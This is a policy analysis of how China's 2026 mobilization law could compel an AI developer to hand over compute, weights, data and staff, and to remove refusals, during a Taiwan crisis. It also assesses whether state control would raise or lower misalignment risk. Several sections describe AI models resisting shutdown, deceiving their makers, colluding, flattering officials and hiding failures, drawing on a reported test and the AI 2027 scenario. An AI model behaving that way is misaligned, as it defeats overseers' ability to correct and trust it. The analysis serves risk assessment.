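In a July article for the Jamestown Foundation on the April draft, Samantha Hoffman, a researcher on Chinese mobilization, argued that the legal system treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset". She based this partly on the new references to data and software and on the duty to prepare in peacetime.

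Her claim is well supported as an account of what the government wants from the civilian economy. The final law strengthens it by defining mobilization as the conversion of economic strength, committing the state to emerging fields and adding expropriation. It is less certain that her claim describes what officials may lawfully take. The articles on data and software apply to military contractors and their suppliers, and there is no public evidence that Moonshot is either. The draft's requisition chapter did not list software. To take an unreleased model from a purely civilian developer, officials would have to interpret "other materials" broadly, rely on the catch-all for special measures or use the new power of expropriation.

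The text supports a permanent requirement to serve both civilian and military purposes only for projects and products in the defense catalog, though Hoffman also concluded that the requirement covers critical and emerging technology generally. Article 10 requires every organization to complete its preparations in peacetime "in accordance with the law", so another provision has to specify what a given company must prepare. At present, the only definite duty for a developer outside the catalog and without military customers is to answer the survey.

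Article 7 covers data closely related to mobilization and requires collection to follow the law, and Article 11 protects trade secrets and personal information. A company could therefore object that a particular demand had no legal basis. Datenna, by contrast, claims that Article 7 removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian companies' data and the military. It describes the article as authority to collect relevant data "from any Chinese entity", but the article does not contain those words.

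Datenna's advice to foreign clients is sounder than its reading of the article. A client that gives sensitive data to a Chinese company should not assume that the army can never get it. But any legal barrier was already weak well before August 2026, because of the peacetime duties in the National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law.

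## What mobilization would do to an AI developer, step by step

This section follows a hypothetical AI developer through a crisis to show how these powers work together. The developer is a private company in Hangzhou with only civilian customers, and it rents its chips from a cloud company whose data center is in Inner Mongolia. It has published the weights of one model and is testing a stronger one when a crisis over Taiwan begins. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine sees a major conflict, particularly one over Taiwan, as the main situation in which the revised law applies.

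The example relies on the April draft's wording for requisition, defense service, special measures and penalties, and legislators changed some of that wording before the vote. Datenna's summary of the final requisition chapter lists facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises, so the final definition of civilian resources probably still omits software and data. "Official interpretation" below means the comments of Xu Kui and Li Weihai in the armed forces' newspaper, though neither speaks for the government.

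### Peacetime: the survey and the plans

Before the crisis, the developer answers the mobilization potential survey. Officials may ask how many engineers it employs or how much compute it rents. They could not easily use the survey to demand the model's weights, because the duty to answer covers information needed for a statistical count. The developer's cloud provider answers separately, and its answer about compute matters more because it owns the chips.

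Local mobilization offices are becoming interested in data. *上海民防之声*, a newsletter for Shanghai's civil defense workers, reports that the city's mobilization office held a study session on digital tools in December 2025, after a lecture by the head of the city's data bureau. One lecture is modest evidence, but it suggests that officials want better information than the old surveys gave them.

Some of the developer's engineers may already be in the reserve pool. Article 34 requires companies to help with reserve work. Li told Tong that the system was moving from choosing people by status to choosing them by ability. If so, officials would be most interested in the engineers the developer needs most.

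The mobilization law gives officials no clear peacetime power to obtain the unreleased weights or the user records, or to have the model's refusals weakened. The intelligence and data laws clearly cover the records and probably cover the weights, if an agency has a qualifying task or investigation. Those laws would give less support to an order to weaken the refusals. The army can download the published weights at any time.

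Article 48 of 党建网's text commits the state to using market mechanisms to build up military research and production, so the army would probably begin by offering the developer a contract. If the developer agreed to adapt a model for a military institute, it would take on a contractor's preparation duties under Article 47. It would also lose its best argument against later demands, that it has nothing to do with military work.

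Preparation for mobilization could protect the compute as well as expose it. Articles 51 and 52 provide for graded protection of important economic targets. If officials designated the Inner Mongolia data center as one, its operator would have to make and rehearse plans for attacks and urgent repairs.

### The first days: measures before any decision

Suppose the crisis begins with a collision at sea and cyberattacks on Chinese ports, and the NPC Standing Committee has not yet decided on mobilization. Officials can still invoke the standing duties to assist and use emergency law to respond to the cyberattacks. If the State Council and the Central Military Commission judge the threat to be direct, they can also use the shortcut in Article 14 of the mobilization law.

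These powers may be hard to tell apart in practice. Article 53 requires governments and military bodies to coordinate their mobilization and emergency plans, including command, specialist teams, information and supplies. The same official could therefore contact the developer under several laws in the same week.

User records are the most exposed asset at this stage. Several statutes clearly allow police or state security officers investigating the cyberattacks to demand them.

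A military intelligence unit that wanted to use the new model to sort intercepted messages could probably get the weights under the National Intelligence Law, but this is an inference that no published case supports.

**Compute.** Authorities in Inner Mongolia could requisition servers to deal with the cyberattacks, but not to prepare for a war. Article 14 of the mobilization law would allow wider requisition if its powers apply before the legislature votes, which seems the more convincing reading. Officials might instead call the cloud company, which would probably free some chips voluntarily. The developer would then have to seek a remedy under its rental contract.

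Officials could extend the travel limits they have already used on AI researchers. At this point, calling up engineers or assigning them to military work would again depend on Article 14.

An agency could ask the developer, as a form of support, to retrain its model to change which requests it refuses. The developer would have its strongest legal objection to this request, but very little time to raise it.

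### Partial mobilization

A week later, the Standing Committee orders partial mobilization in several coastal provinces, including Zhejiang, where Hangzhou is. The heavier duties now begin. Under the April draft, officials may take special measures only in the area under mobilization, which does not include Inner Mongolia.

The draft's requisition article does not contain the same limit. But Article 15 of the final law has local governments organize mobilization within their own territory, following tasks set by higher authorities, so Hangzhou could not easily requisition servers in another region. Beijing could solve this by extending the mobilization decision to Inner Mongolia, and the region's data centers would be a good reason to.

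| Asset | Closest power | How surely it applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Requisition of facilities, equipment and premises | Clearly, though the order would go to the cloud company | Text |
| Unreleased weights | Priority supply of technology, data and software to military contractors | Clearly if the developer supplies a contractor, doubtfully if not | Text for suppliers, inference for others |
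| Data | The same priority rule, plus the peacetime data and intelligence laws | Clearly for user records in an investigation, less clearly for training data | Text for records, partly inference for training data |
| Staff | Call-up, defense service and support that ministries organize | Clearly for people earmarked for call-up, fairly clearly for others | Text, with official interpretation on technical specialists |
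| Control over refusals | Catch-all special measures, or rules on modifying requisitioned property | Uncertain | Inference |

On the day of the decision, the developer still has no military customers, so officials would have to interpret a provision loosely to take the new model. They could quickly remove this obstacle by giving the developer military work. If an arms maker wanted a language model to help plan repairs, a ministry could use Article 49, on support for military contractors, to assign the developer to the task, and the developer probably could not decline.

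If the arms maker had ordinary internet access, the developer could run the model for it instead of handing over the weights. A military unit on a closed network would probably insist on a copy of the weights.

Officials could mobilize the staff individually or as a team, and Article 36 requires employers to help with call-ups. The special measures allow unusual working arrangements inside companies, which might mean longer shifts or cancelled leave. Governments can also evacuate people and supplies under Article 55, so the engineers might have to move inland if missiles threatened the coast.

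Defense service does not clearly cover some of this work. Maintaining a model that a combat unit uses would qualify as support for military operations, but training a new one might not. An official who wanted research would have a better case under Article 49.

The draft's rules on modifying requisitioned property might let officials have the model's refusals removed, if they treated the model as requisitioned property and the removal as a modification. The rules suit work such as strengthening a ferry's ramp so it can carry tanks. The military sets the requirements, and the organization doing the work must meet them and deliver on time. Applying these rules to a model's refusals is an inference, and neither Xu nor Li suggests it.

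The draft's rules for communication platforms might require the developer to make its public chatbot refuse more questions about the war while it prepared a military version that refused fewer.

### The end of mobilization

Months later the threat passes, and the Standing Committee lifts the measures under Article 19. Compute is the easiest asset to return. The government gives the servers back to the cloud company, which can rent them to the developer again. If the government expropriated them, however, the developer has to find other chips.

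The weights are much harder to return in any useful sense, because the army may still have copies of both the original model and the version without refusals. The duty to restore modified property covers undoing the work on a ferry's ramp, but the draft contains no duty to delete copies of a model. Article 11 bans leaking trade secrets, but that would not stop the army from using the copies.

If the state expropriated the weights, the developer might lose the right to run its own model. Officials would have little reason to do this, because a copy would serve the army just as well. Copied user records and training data raise the same problem of deletion.

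The engineers return to their employer, which has paid them throughout. They must still keep the secrets they learned, possibly including faults they saw in the military version. The developer can restore the refusals in its own products by going back to its earlier weights, but the draft gives it no right to inspect the army's version. The standing duties to assist continue, so an intelligence agency could ask for the next model too.

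### How safety practices could give way

The mobilization law does not suspend safety testing. When the crisis began, the developer was testing whether its new model would help with hacking, hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. Chinese rules require little of this testing, so several ordinary pressures could end it even if no one decided to make the model less safe.

Article 49 requires contractors to deliver on time. A fairly safe inference is that developers would do less testing as a result. Testers may need weeks to build realistic situations and review what the model did in them, while an army in a crisis may want the model within days.

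The developer's one useful counterargument would be that a model that resists shutdown is arguably defective. Article 49 also requires good quality, and the draft penalizes goods or services that fall short of military purchasing requirements. But a buyer that checks only how quickly and accurately the model translates could accept one that behaves badly in rare situations.

**Lost compute and staff.** The draft's text plainly allows officials to requisition the machines used for testing. Li's comment that mobilization extends to scheduling compute, which is official interpretation, suggests that officials might redirect computing capacity without taking the machines.

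If the developer lost half its chips, it would have to choose between serving users, training and testing. It would probably cut voluntary safety tests, though this is an inference from its incentives. Users would notice an outage at once and the army would notice a late delivery, but nobody outside the company is waiting for the test results. Testing would probably also suffer if the engineers who understood the new model best had to leave for a military project.

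**Orders to remove refusals.** No article in these laws mentions an order to remove a model's refusals, so both the order and its effects are inference. An army has ordinary reasons to want a model that will discuss explosives or look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A well-guarded version for trained users might do little harm, unless it leaked or the retraining had side effects that nobody had time to check. A developer that had removed hacking material from its training data, as Moonshot did, might also have to restore it.

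This is less likely than losing time, chips or staff, because an official has to decide on it and the developer may be able to argue for something narrower.

**Secrecy.** Article 11 protects state secrets, trade secrets and "work secrets", which are sensitive matters in government work that do not qualify as state secrets. In the official interpretation, Xu described the confidentiality duty as new.

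Mobilization could make safety faults harder to find and report, though this is an inference. Outside testers such as Fangcun AI could keep testing the public service, but they might not know a military version existed. If the developer's engineers found a serious fault in that version, they might hesitate to warn other companies with similar models because they could not be sure whether a warning would reveal a work secret.

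**Penalties for delay.** Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war* reports that people who refuse orders or deliberately delay could face penalties and fines. In the April draft, delaying military procurement is punishable only if deliberate, but the grounds on requisition and specialist support do not include the word "deliberate". The company first receives an order to comply by a deadline, so it might finish a short test before any penalty applied.

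Officials have their own reason to hurry, because the draft provides for discipline if they delay in organizing support for military contractors. It has no specific penalty for skipping a safety test, although officials could face discipline if their negligence caused serious losses. It is an inference that managers would respond by testing less, but punishment for being late is a much more immediate risk than punishment for a fault that may never appear.

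### Practical limits on mobilizing an AI developer

Chips are probably the tightest limit, because US export controls restrict what China can buy and officials could not easily replace the chips they took. The draft allows requisition only when stockpiles cannot meet the need in time, so a government reserve of chips might delay requisition from the developer. Article 42 would let the State Council and the Central Military Commission, or a body they authorize, approve the release of such a reserve.

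Without a reserve, the army would have to take chips from someone already using them. It might take them from the cloud company's other customers, which could include banks and hospitals. Taking them from the developer would slow its work on new models at a time when Beijing wanted to keep up with American companies.

The Jamestown Foundation cites a March 2026 article in *Soul of China* that asked whether the state could keep mobilizing people, goods, money and technology through an intense war without creating serious economic and social risks. Officials who expected a long conflict would have good reason to leave some developers alone.

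**Staff cooperation.** The state can order an engineer to report for work and punish absence. Halfhearted work is much harder to detect, because training a model involves many failed experiments even when everyone is trying hard. An official without technical knowledge would have to rely on the engineer's colleagues to judge the effort.

Many engineers might help willingly, especially if they believed China was under attack. Cooperation would be harder to maintain in a long crisis or an unpopular war. Moving the best people into military projects would also weaken the company, and the army might want its next model.

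**Open models.** The army may not need the developer's help, because its units could download the published model and adapt it on their own machines, as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama. An older model may be good enough for translation or for summarizing reports. The Jamestown Foundation cites a March 2026 analysis in the armed forces' newspaper that described civilian technology and infrastructure as things the military can integrate directly into its combat system.

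Releasing a model openly reduces the pressure on its developer but does little for safety. The army would not get the filters the developer runs around its own service, and the developer might never hear about faults soldiers found. The army would still need chips and people who could adapt the model. Officials would have a strong reason to pursue an unreleased model only if it could do something important that the published one could not.

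**Compensation.** The draft defines civilian resources as those that organizations "own or use", so rented chips count. The developer might claim compensation alongside the cloud company, although the draft has no rule for dividing a payment between an owner and a user. The developer could fairly easily add up its rent and salaries during an interrupted training run, but it would be harder to prove that losing customers to a competitor was a direct economic loss.

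Article 9 divides mobilization costs between central and local budgets. A local government that expected to pay part of the bill would have a reason to take less or pay late. In a severe crisis, the cost probably wouldn't stop it from taking equipment the army urgently needed.

The mobilization office in Hangzhou, the authorities in Inner Mongolia, an industry ministry and an intelligence agency could all make demands on this developer. Article 17 makes the national mobilization commission responsible for coordinating mobilization, but separate agencies carry out its decisions. If two of them wanted the same chips, the cloud company might have to wait for an answer from Beijing.

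Domino Theory reported a wartime shortfall in drones, which suggests that civilian companies are hard to mobilize even when officials can count their factories and aircraft. An AI developer is harder to assess because much of its value lies in unreleased files and a small team's knowledge.

The Jamestown Foundation says civilian technology can be converted quickly only if civilian and military systems share common data standards. Without them, the survey in Zhejiang might list the chips as the developer's capacity, while the survey in Inner Mongolia lists them as the cloud company's. Planners in the two places could then assign the same chips to different tasks.

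## Would state control in a crisis make misaligned AI more or less dangerous?

The effect of state control probably depends on the kind of crisis. In a war or a confrontation over Taiwan, officials would want capable models quickly, and their power over developers would probably make a misaligned model more dangerous. If the crisis began with an AI system that its operators could not stop, officials could use much the same powers to shut down data centers across the country, which could reduce the danger. Nobody has observed either case, so both judgments are inferences.

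### The argument for more danger

Put together from published warnings about AI races, the argument has five premises:

1. A severe crisis makes fast deployment more valuable to officials and delay more costly.
2. Chinese law lets the state impose that priority on AI developers.
3. Developers cut short their tests for dangerous behavior and weaken what their models refuse to do.
4. At least one of these models is misaligned, and the army gives it access to weapons, networks or planning.
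5. Secrecy leaves fewer people who could notice the fault and correct it.

The legal premise has the best support, although officials might first have to give a purely civilian developer some military work.

Some evidence suggests that fear of falling behind makes Chinese officials less strict. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership loosens its control over technology when it feels vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. During the loosening after ChatGPT appeared, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". A crisis that cut off China's chip supply could revive that view. But the cycle covers only four periods, all in peacetime, and most of the rules were about online content.

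An American dispute shows how a military may treat a developer's limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which did not want its Claude models used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the clash as a contest over who sets the limits, and predicts that a government will harden its position once it depends on a model. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than safety tests, but it arose without any mobilization, and a Chinese developer would have less room to resist.

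The claim that developers would cut their testing is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because Chinese rules require little testing for loss of control.

The fourth premise is the most speculative. Fangcun AI's finding that a DeepSeek model resisted shutdown is relevant, but it does not show that the model has lasting aims of its own or that a military version would behave the same way. To cause a catastrophe rather than a damaging malfunction, a model would also have to evade its supervisors' control or run in so many systems that switching it off was impractical.

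As for secrecy, the duties are in the statutes, but their effect on finding faults is inferred.

The full argument depends on all five premises, so it is weaker than its best-supported parts. Lesser harms require fewer premises. For example, an unreliable model in a targeting system could kill people without having any hidden aims.

### What happens to China in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of this kind, follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as AI systems take over AI research. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, accepts that the country is falling behind and starts to nationalize AI research. Companies share ideas at first, and later model weights. Over a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, and the government builds a secure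 data center zone for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

The nationalization in AI 2027 involves no Chinese statute, mobilization decision or compensation. The scenario does include an American law. In one ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. In China, the leader's decision is enough. That is a reasonable simplification in a system where the Party decides first, but it means the scenario is not evidence of what the mobilization law allows. China's nationalization also begins because of a technology race, without a war or declared emergency.

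Nothing on this scale had happened by December 2026, although the travel limits and the screening of DeepSeek's investors were milder steps in the same direction. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba still competed with one another. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* found, using the government's register of AI services, that private companies had dominated both the development and the deployment of models since 2023.

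The scenario has two endings, and Chinese leaders worry about misalignment in both. The endings differ mainly in what an American committee of company and government representatives does when OpenBrain's model shows signs of working against its makers.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. Chinese safety researchers then frighten their leader by arguing that AI is misaligned, and he offers major concessions for a treaty to pause development. Washington refuses because it is winning. By 2028 China's AI is misaligned too. The two countries' systems secretly cooperate, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

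In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and researchers uncover the model's deception and build a safer model. China's leaders suspect that DeepCent's model has the same fault but believe they cannot risk slowing down. They order the company to adopt a quick alignment method that looks good to everyone in the room but fails.

State control does not determine the outcome in either ending, since a government body helps cause the disaster in one and helps prevent it in the other. The outcome depends on how far officials think they can slow down without losing. That belief also links a real mobilization to weaker safety.

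### Critics and revised forecasts

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned the assumption that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers". He also expected progress to take longer than AI 2027 predicts. If he is right about those powers, a misaligned model inside one army would be a serious danger but would not decide everyone's future.

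Another critic, SE Gyges, argues in a response to *AI 2027* that readers broadly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. Gyges cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance indicated that he had read the scenario.

In an alternative story, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, someone destroys the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. China pools its resources to overtake the United States, but replacement factories will take more than four years to build, so neither country can train much larger models in the meantime. A crisis over Taiwan, the kind most likely to trigger mobilization, could therefore slow the most dangerous kind of AI progress. It would not stop an army from using the models and chips it already had.

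The AI Futures Project, the research group whose members wrote the scenario, has revised its forecasts several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

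The change in November was much sharper. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think that 2027 will likely bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

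This revision is about speed at an American company and does not confirm the scenario's account of Chinese nationalization, but it still matters for China. Regulators and developers may have much less time to build tests for loss of control before models become far more capable. Lifland and colleagues also warn that if an American company trains such a researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Chinese officials could then control a model stronger than any that Chinese safety teams had studied.

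Others outside this group are also alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also covers many skeptics.

### Would Beijing take over its AI companies?

Most published analyses predict that China would stop short of nationalizing AI companies. The Cairo Review describes the likely Chinese approach as "state steering", because Beijing can already influence companies through registration, data rules, purchasing and the allocation of compute. According to the article, seizing a leading developer could drive away its best researchers and slow its work.

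War on the Rocks similarly describes Beijing's relationship with its technology companies as opportunistic rather than strictly one of command. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* interprets the state's recent investment in DeepSeek as a way to coordinate the company's products with the rest of the AI supply chain.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, gives more weight to central direction, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) is a top priority of an increasingly centralized Party planning system. Success would tie such models to Party-state governance, including how developers align and deploy them. Companies could still be privately owned, since officials can set a company's goals without owning it.

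In July 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release. The writers described three outcomes:

- The company releases the model openly, and officials deal with the consequences.
- Ministries and trusted companies get access first, and the public gets a restricted version later.
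- The state keeps the full model for itself, including for defense, and allows only a weakened public version.

Four contributors put the chance of the state keeping the model at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Irene Zhang gave the highest estimate, citing China's history of secret strategic projects, such as its early nuclear weapons program, and arguing that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Moonshot's public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October fits the open outcome better, though the company first reduced the model's hacking ability.

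Of the three versions, misalignment is hardest to detect in the secret one, because independent groups could test only the public model. But the secret version would also be the hardest for terrorists and criminals to obtain, so a lock-down could reduce misuse.

### Crisis powers as a brake

State control could make misaligned AI less dangerous because a government able to take over a data center can also switch it off. Officials could stop a training run by requisitioning the chips, or isolate a misbehaving system by restricting network communications. They could use the mobilization potential survey to locate large clusters, which would be necessary to enforce a nationwide halt. The catalog of products with defense requirements could also become a way to require reliability tests.

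State control could also protect model weights. Officials could forbid a developer to publish a dangerous model, and they could move the weights to a guarded site and limit who could copy them. In *AI 2027*, China isolates its main data centers from outside networks, and American cyberattacks fail to do serious immediate damage. A single national project might also end the rivalry that pushes Chinese developers to release models quickly, though its leaders could still feel pressure from American developers.

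In a modest example of a government restraining AI, the United States temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after learning of a reported way around the model's safeguards, although Anthropic considered broad restrictions unjustified. The Cairo Review stresses that it was unclear which American agency had the authority to decide. China's Party leadership could probably settle such a question faster.

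Beijing could stop one company without mobilization, however, just as it used ordinary financial rules to halt Ant's share listing. If officials wanted to stop AI work, mobilization would mainly help them stop many developers and cloud companies at once. It would add much more to their power to speed up AI development, because ordinary regulation is better at forbidding work than at making engineers do it.

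Mobilization may also reverse officials' incentives. In ChinaTalk's story of staged access, officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to take the blame for releasing it. That caution would allow more time for safety tests. After a mobilization decision, the penalties for delay might make approving a poorly tested model safer for their careers.

Xi Jinping warned at a 2025 Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China has since pursued technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems more concretely. The 2025 national emergency plan covers AI incidents, and the governance framework issued that September lists loss of control as a risk. At a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI that "always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation.

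The economic planning commission has repeated this message. In June 2026 its vice-minister Zhou Haibing, paraphrasing Xi, said China should control risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on supervising AI. Local mobilization offices answer to the commission, so the officials preparing the economy for war work for an agency that has publicly endorsed AI safety.

It is hard to tell how far these statements would guide decisions in a crisis. One ChinaTalk contributor suspected that Xi's July speech was partly meant to please foreigners. Another observed that the government did not seem to monitor new models for hacking or biological capabilities. An emergency plan also helps only after somebody recognizes an incident, and a model that hides its faults would delay that recognition.

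The Party's desire for control is a more dependable reason for caution than any speech, because a ruling party that fears independent centers of power has an interest in AI that obeys it. But officials have mostly checked obedience by asking what a model says about politics, and a model could pass every such check and still resist being shut down. Central control also makes the whole industry depend on the Party's judgment. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that developers once had wide latitude over advanced AI safety and may now hesitate to depart from what they think the Party wants. If the Party signaled that it wanted speed, most companies might stop doing voluntary safety tests.

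The 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear decisions has no means of verification, and it does not cover AI systems that might interpret radar data or recommend a response. A Chinese position paper on military AI, submitted to a UN weapons meeting in December 2021, went further by calling for people to be able to halt AI weapons at any time. Three years earlier, however, China had proposed a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons that covered only systems nobody could switch off, which excludes most weapons an army would want to build.

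These diplomatic positions do not show what military units do in practice. The Cairo Review cites the official formula for military AI, "safe, reliable, controllable", and interprets it to mean that the state has final authority. But an officer with final authority over a system can still be unable to tell when its advice is bad.

### Could a misaligned model exploit a crisis?

Keeping a human in charge of a decision protects less if that person relies on a misaligned model for information. *AI 2027* depicts this danger in its race ending, where OpenBrain's model convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders agree to remove humans from more decisions. Chinese models make the same argument in Beijing. Each country's military buildup then makes the warnings from the other country's models look accurate.

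A Chinese mobilization would give misaligned AI similar opportunities. The armed forces' newspaper has described how large models could help turn civilian resources into military capability. A misaligned model in that role might overstate how much compute the war effort needed, or recommend itself for more tasks. This is conjecture, and it assumes the model can plan and deceive over long periods without giving itself away.

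A simpler failure is more plausible. *AI 2027* also describes earlier models that flatter their users and hide evidence of failed work but have no plan to gain power. If officials wanted to hear that a blockade would succeed, such a model might tell them so. In a crisis they would have less time to check the answer and perhaps fewer colleagues willing to disagree.

Human advisers are an imperfect defense, because many have interests of their own. One ChinaTalk contributor noted that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the Chinese government about AI also has a stake in the AI race. A developer's executives might play down a fault to keep a contract, or exaggerate one in a rival's system. Officials could reduce both problems by keeping a few testers who work for no developer and giving them access to the military versions of the systems.

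### How fear of mobilization could speed up the race

A foreign government may react to what it thinks Beijing could do, regardless of what Chinese law allows. If American officials believe that China can put all its AI companies to work for the army within weeks, they have a reason to move faster. The AI Futures Project concludes that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. Fear of a Chinese mobilization could therefore lead American developers to weaken their own testing, even if the mobilization never happens.

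The Cairo Review describes the same process from the Chinese side. If Washington treats advanced AI mainly as something to deny China, Beijing will see American developers as part of a national security project and American safety standards as a way to shut China out. Both governments then have more reason to pull their companies closer to the state. Accurate accounts of how independent Chinese developers still are could ease some of this fear, but the 2026 revision of the mobilization law makes them harder to believe.

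Chinese and American readers of the AI 2027 scenario may be worrying about different things. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which focused on the first few days after the scenario appeared, found that many Chinese reports concentrated on the technology and omitted China, DeepCent and the race with the United States. If SE Gyges is right, much of the American audience took the scenario as a warning about China.

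Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the people who wrote the scenario proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. It would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Beijing's power over its companies would help it keep such a promise, since it could hold every developer to the same limit. Verification would be harder, because foreign inspectors would need to know where China's AI chips are and what they are being used for, and officials may treat the mobilization system's records of those chips as state secrets.
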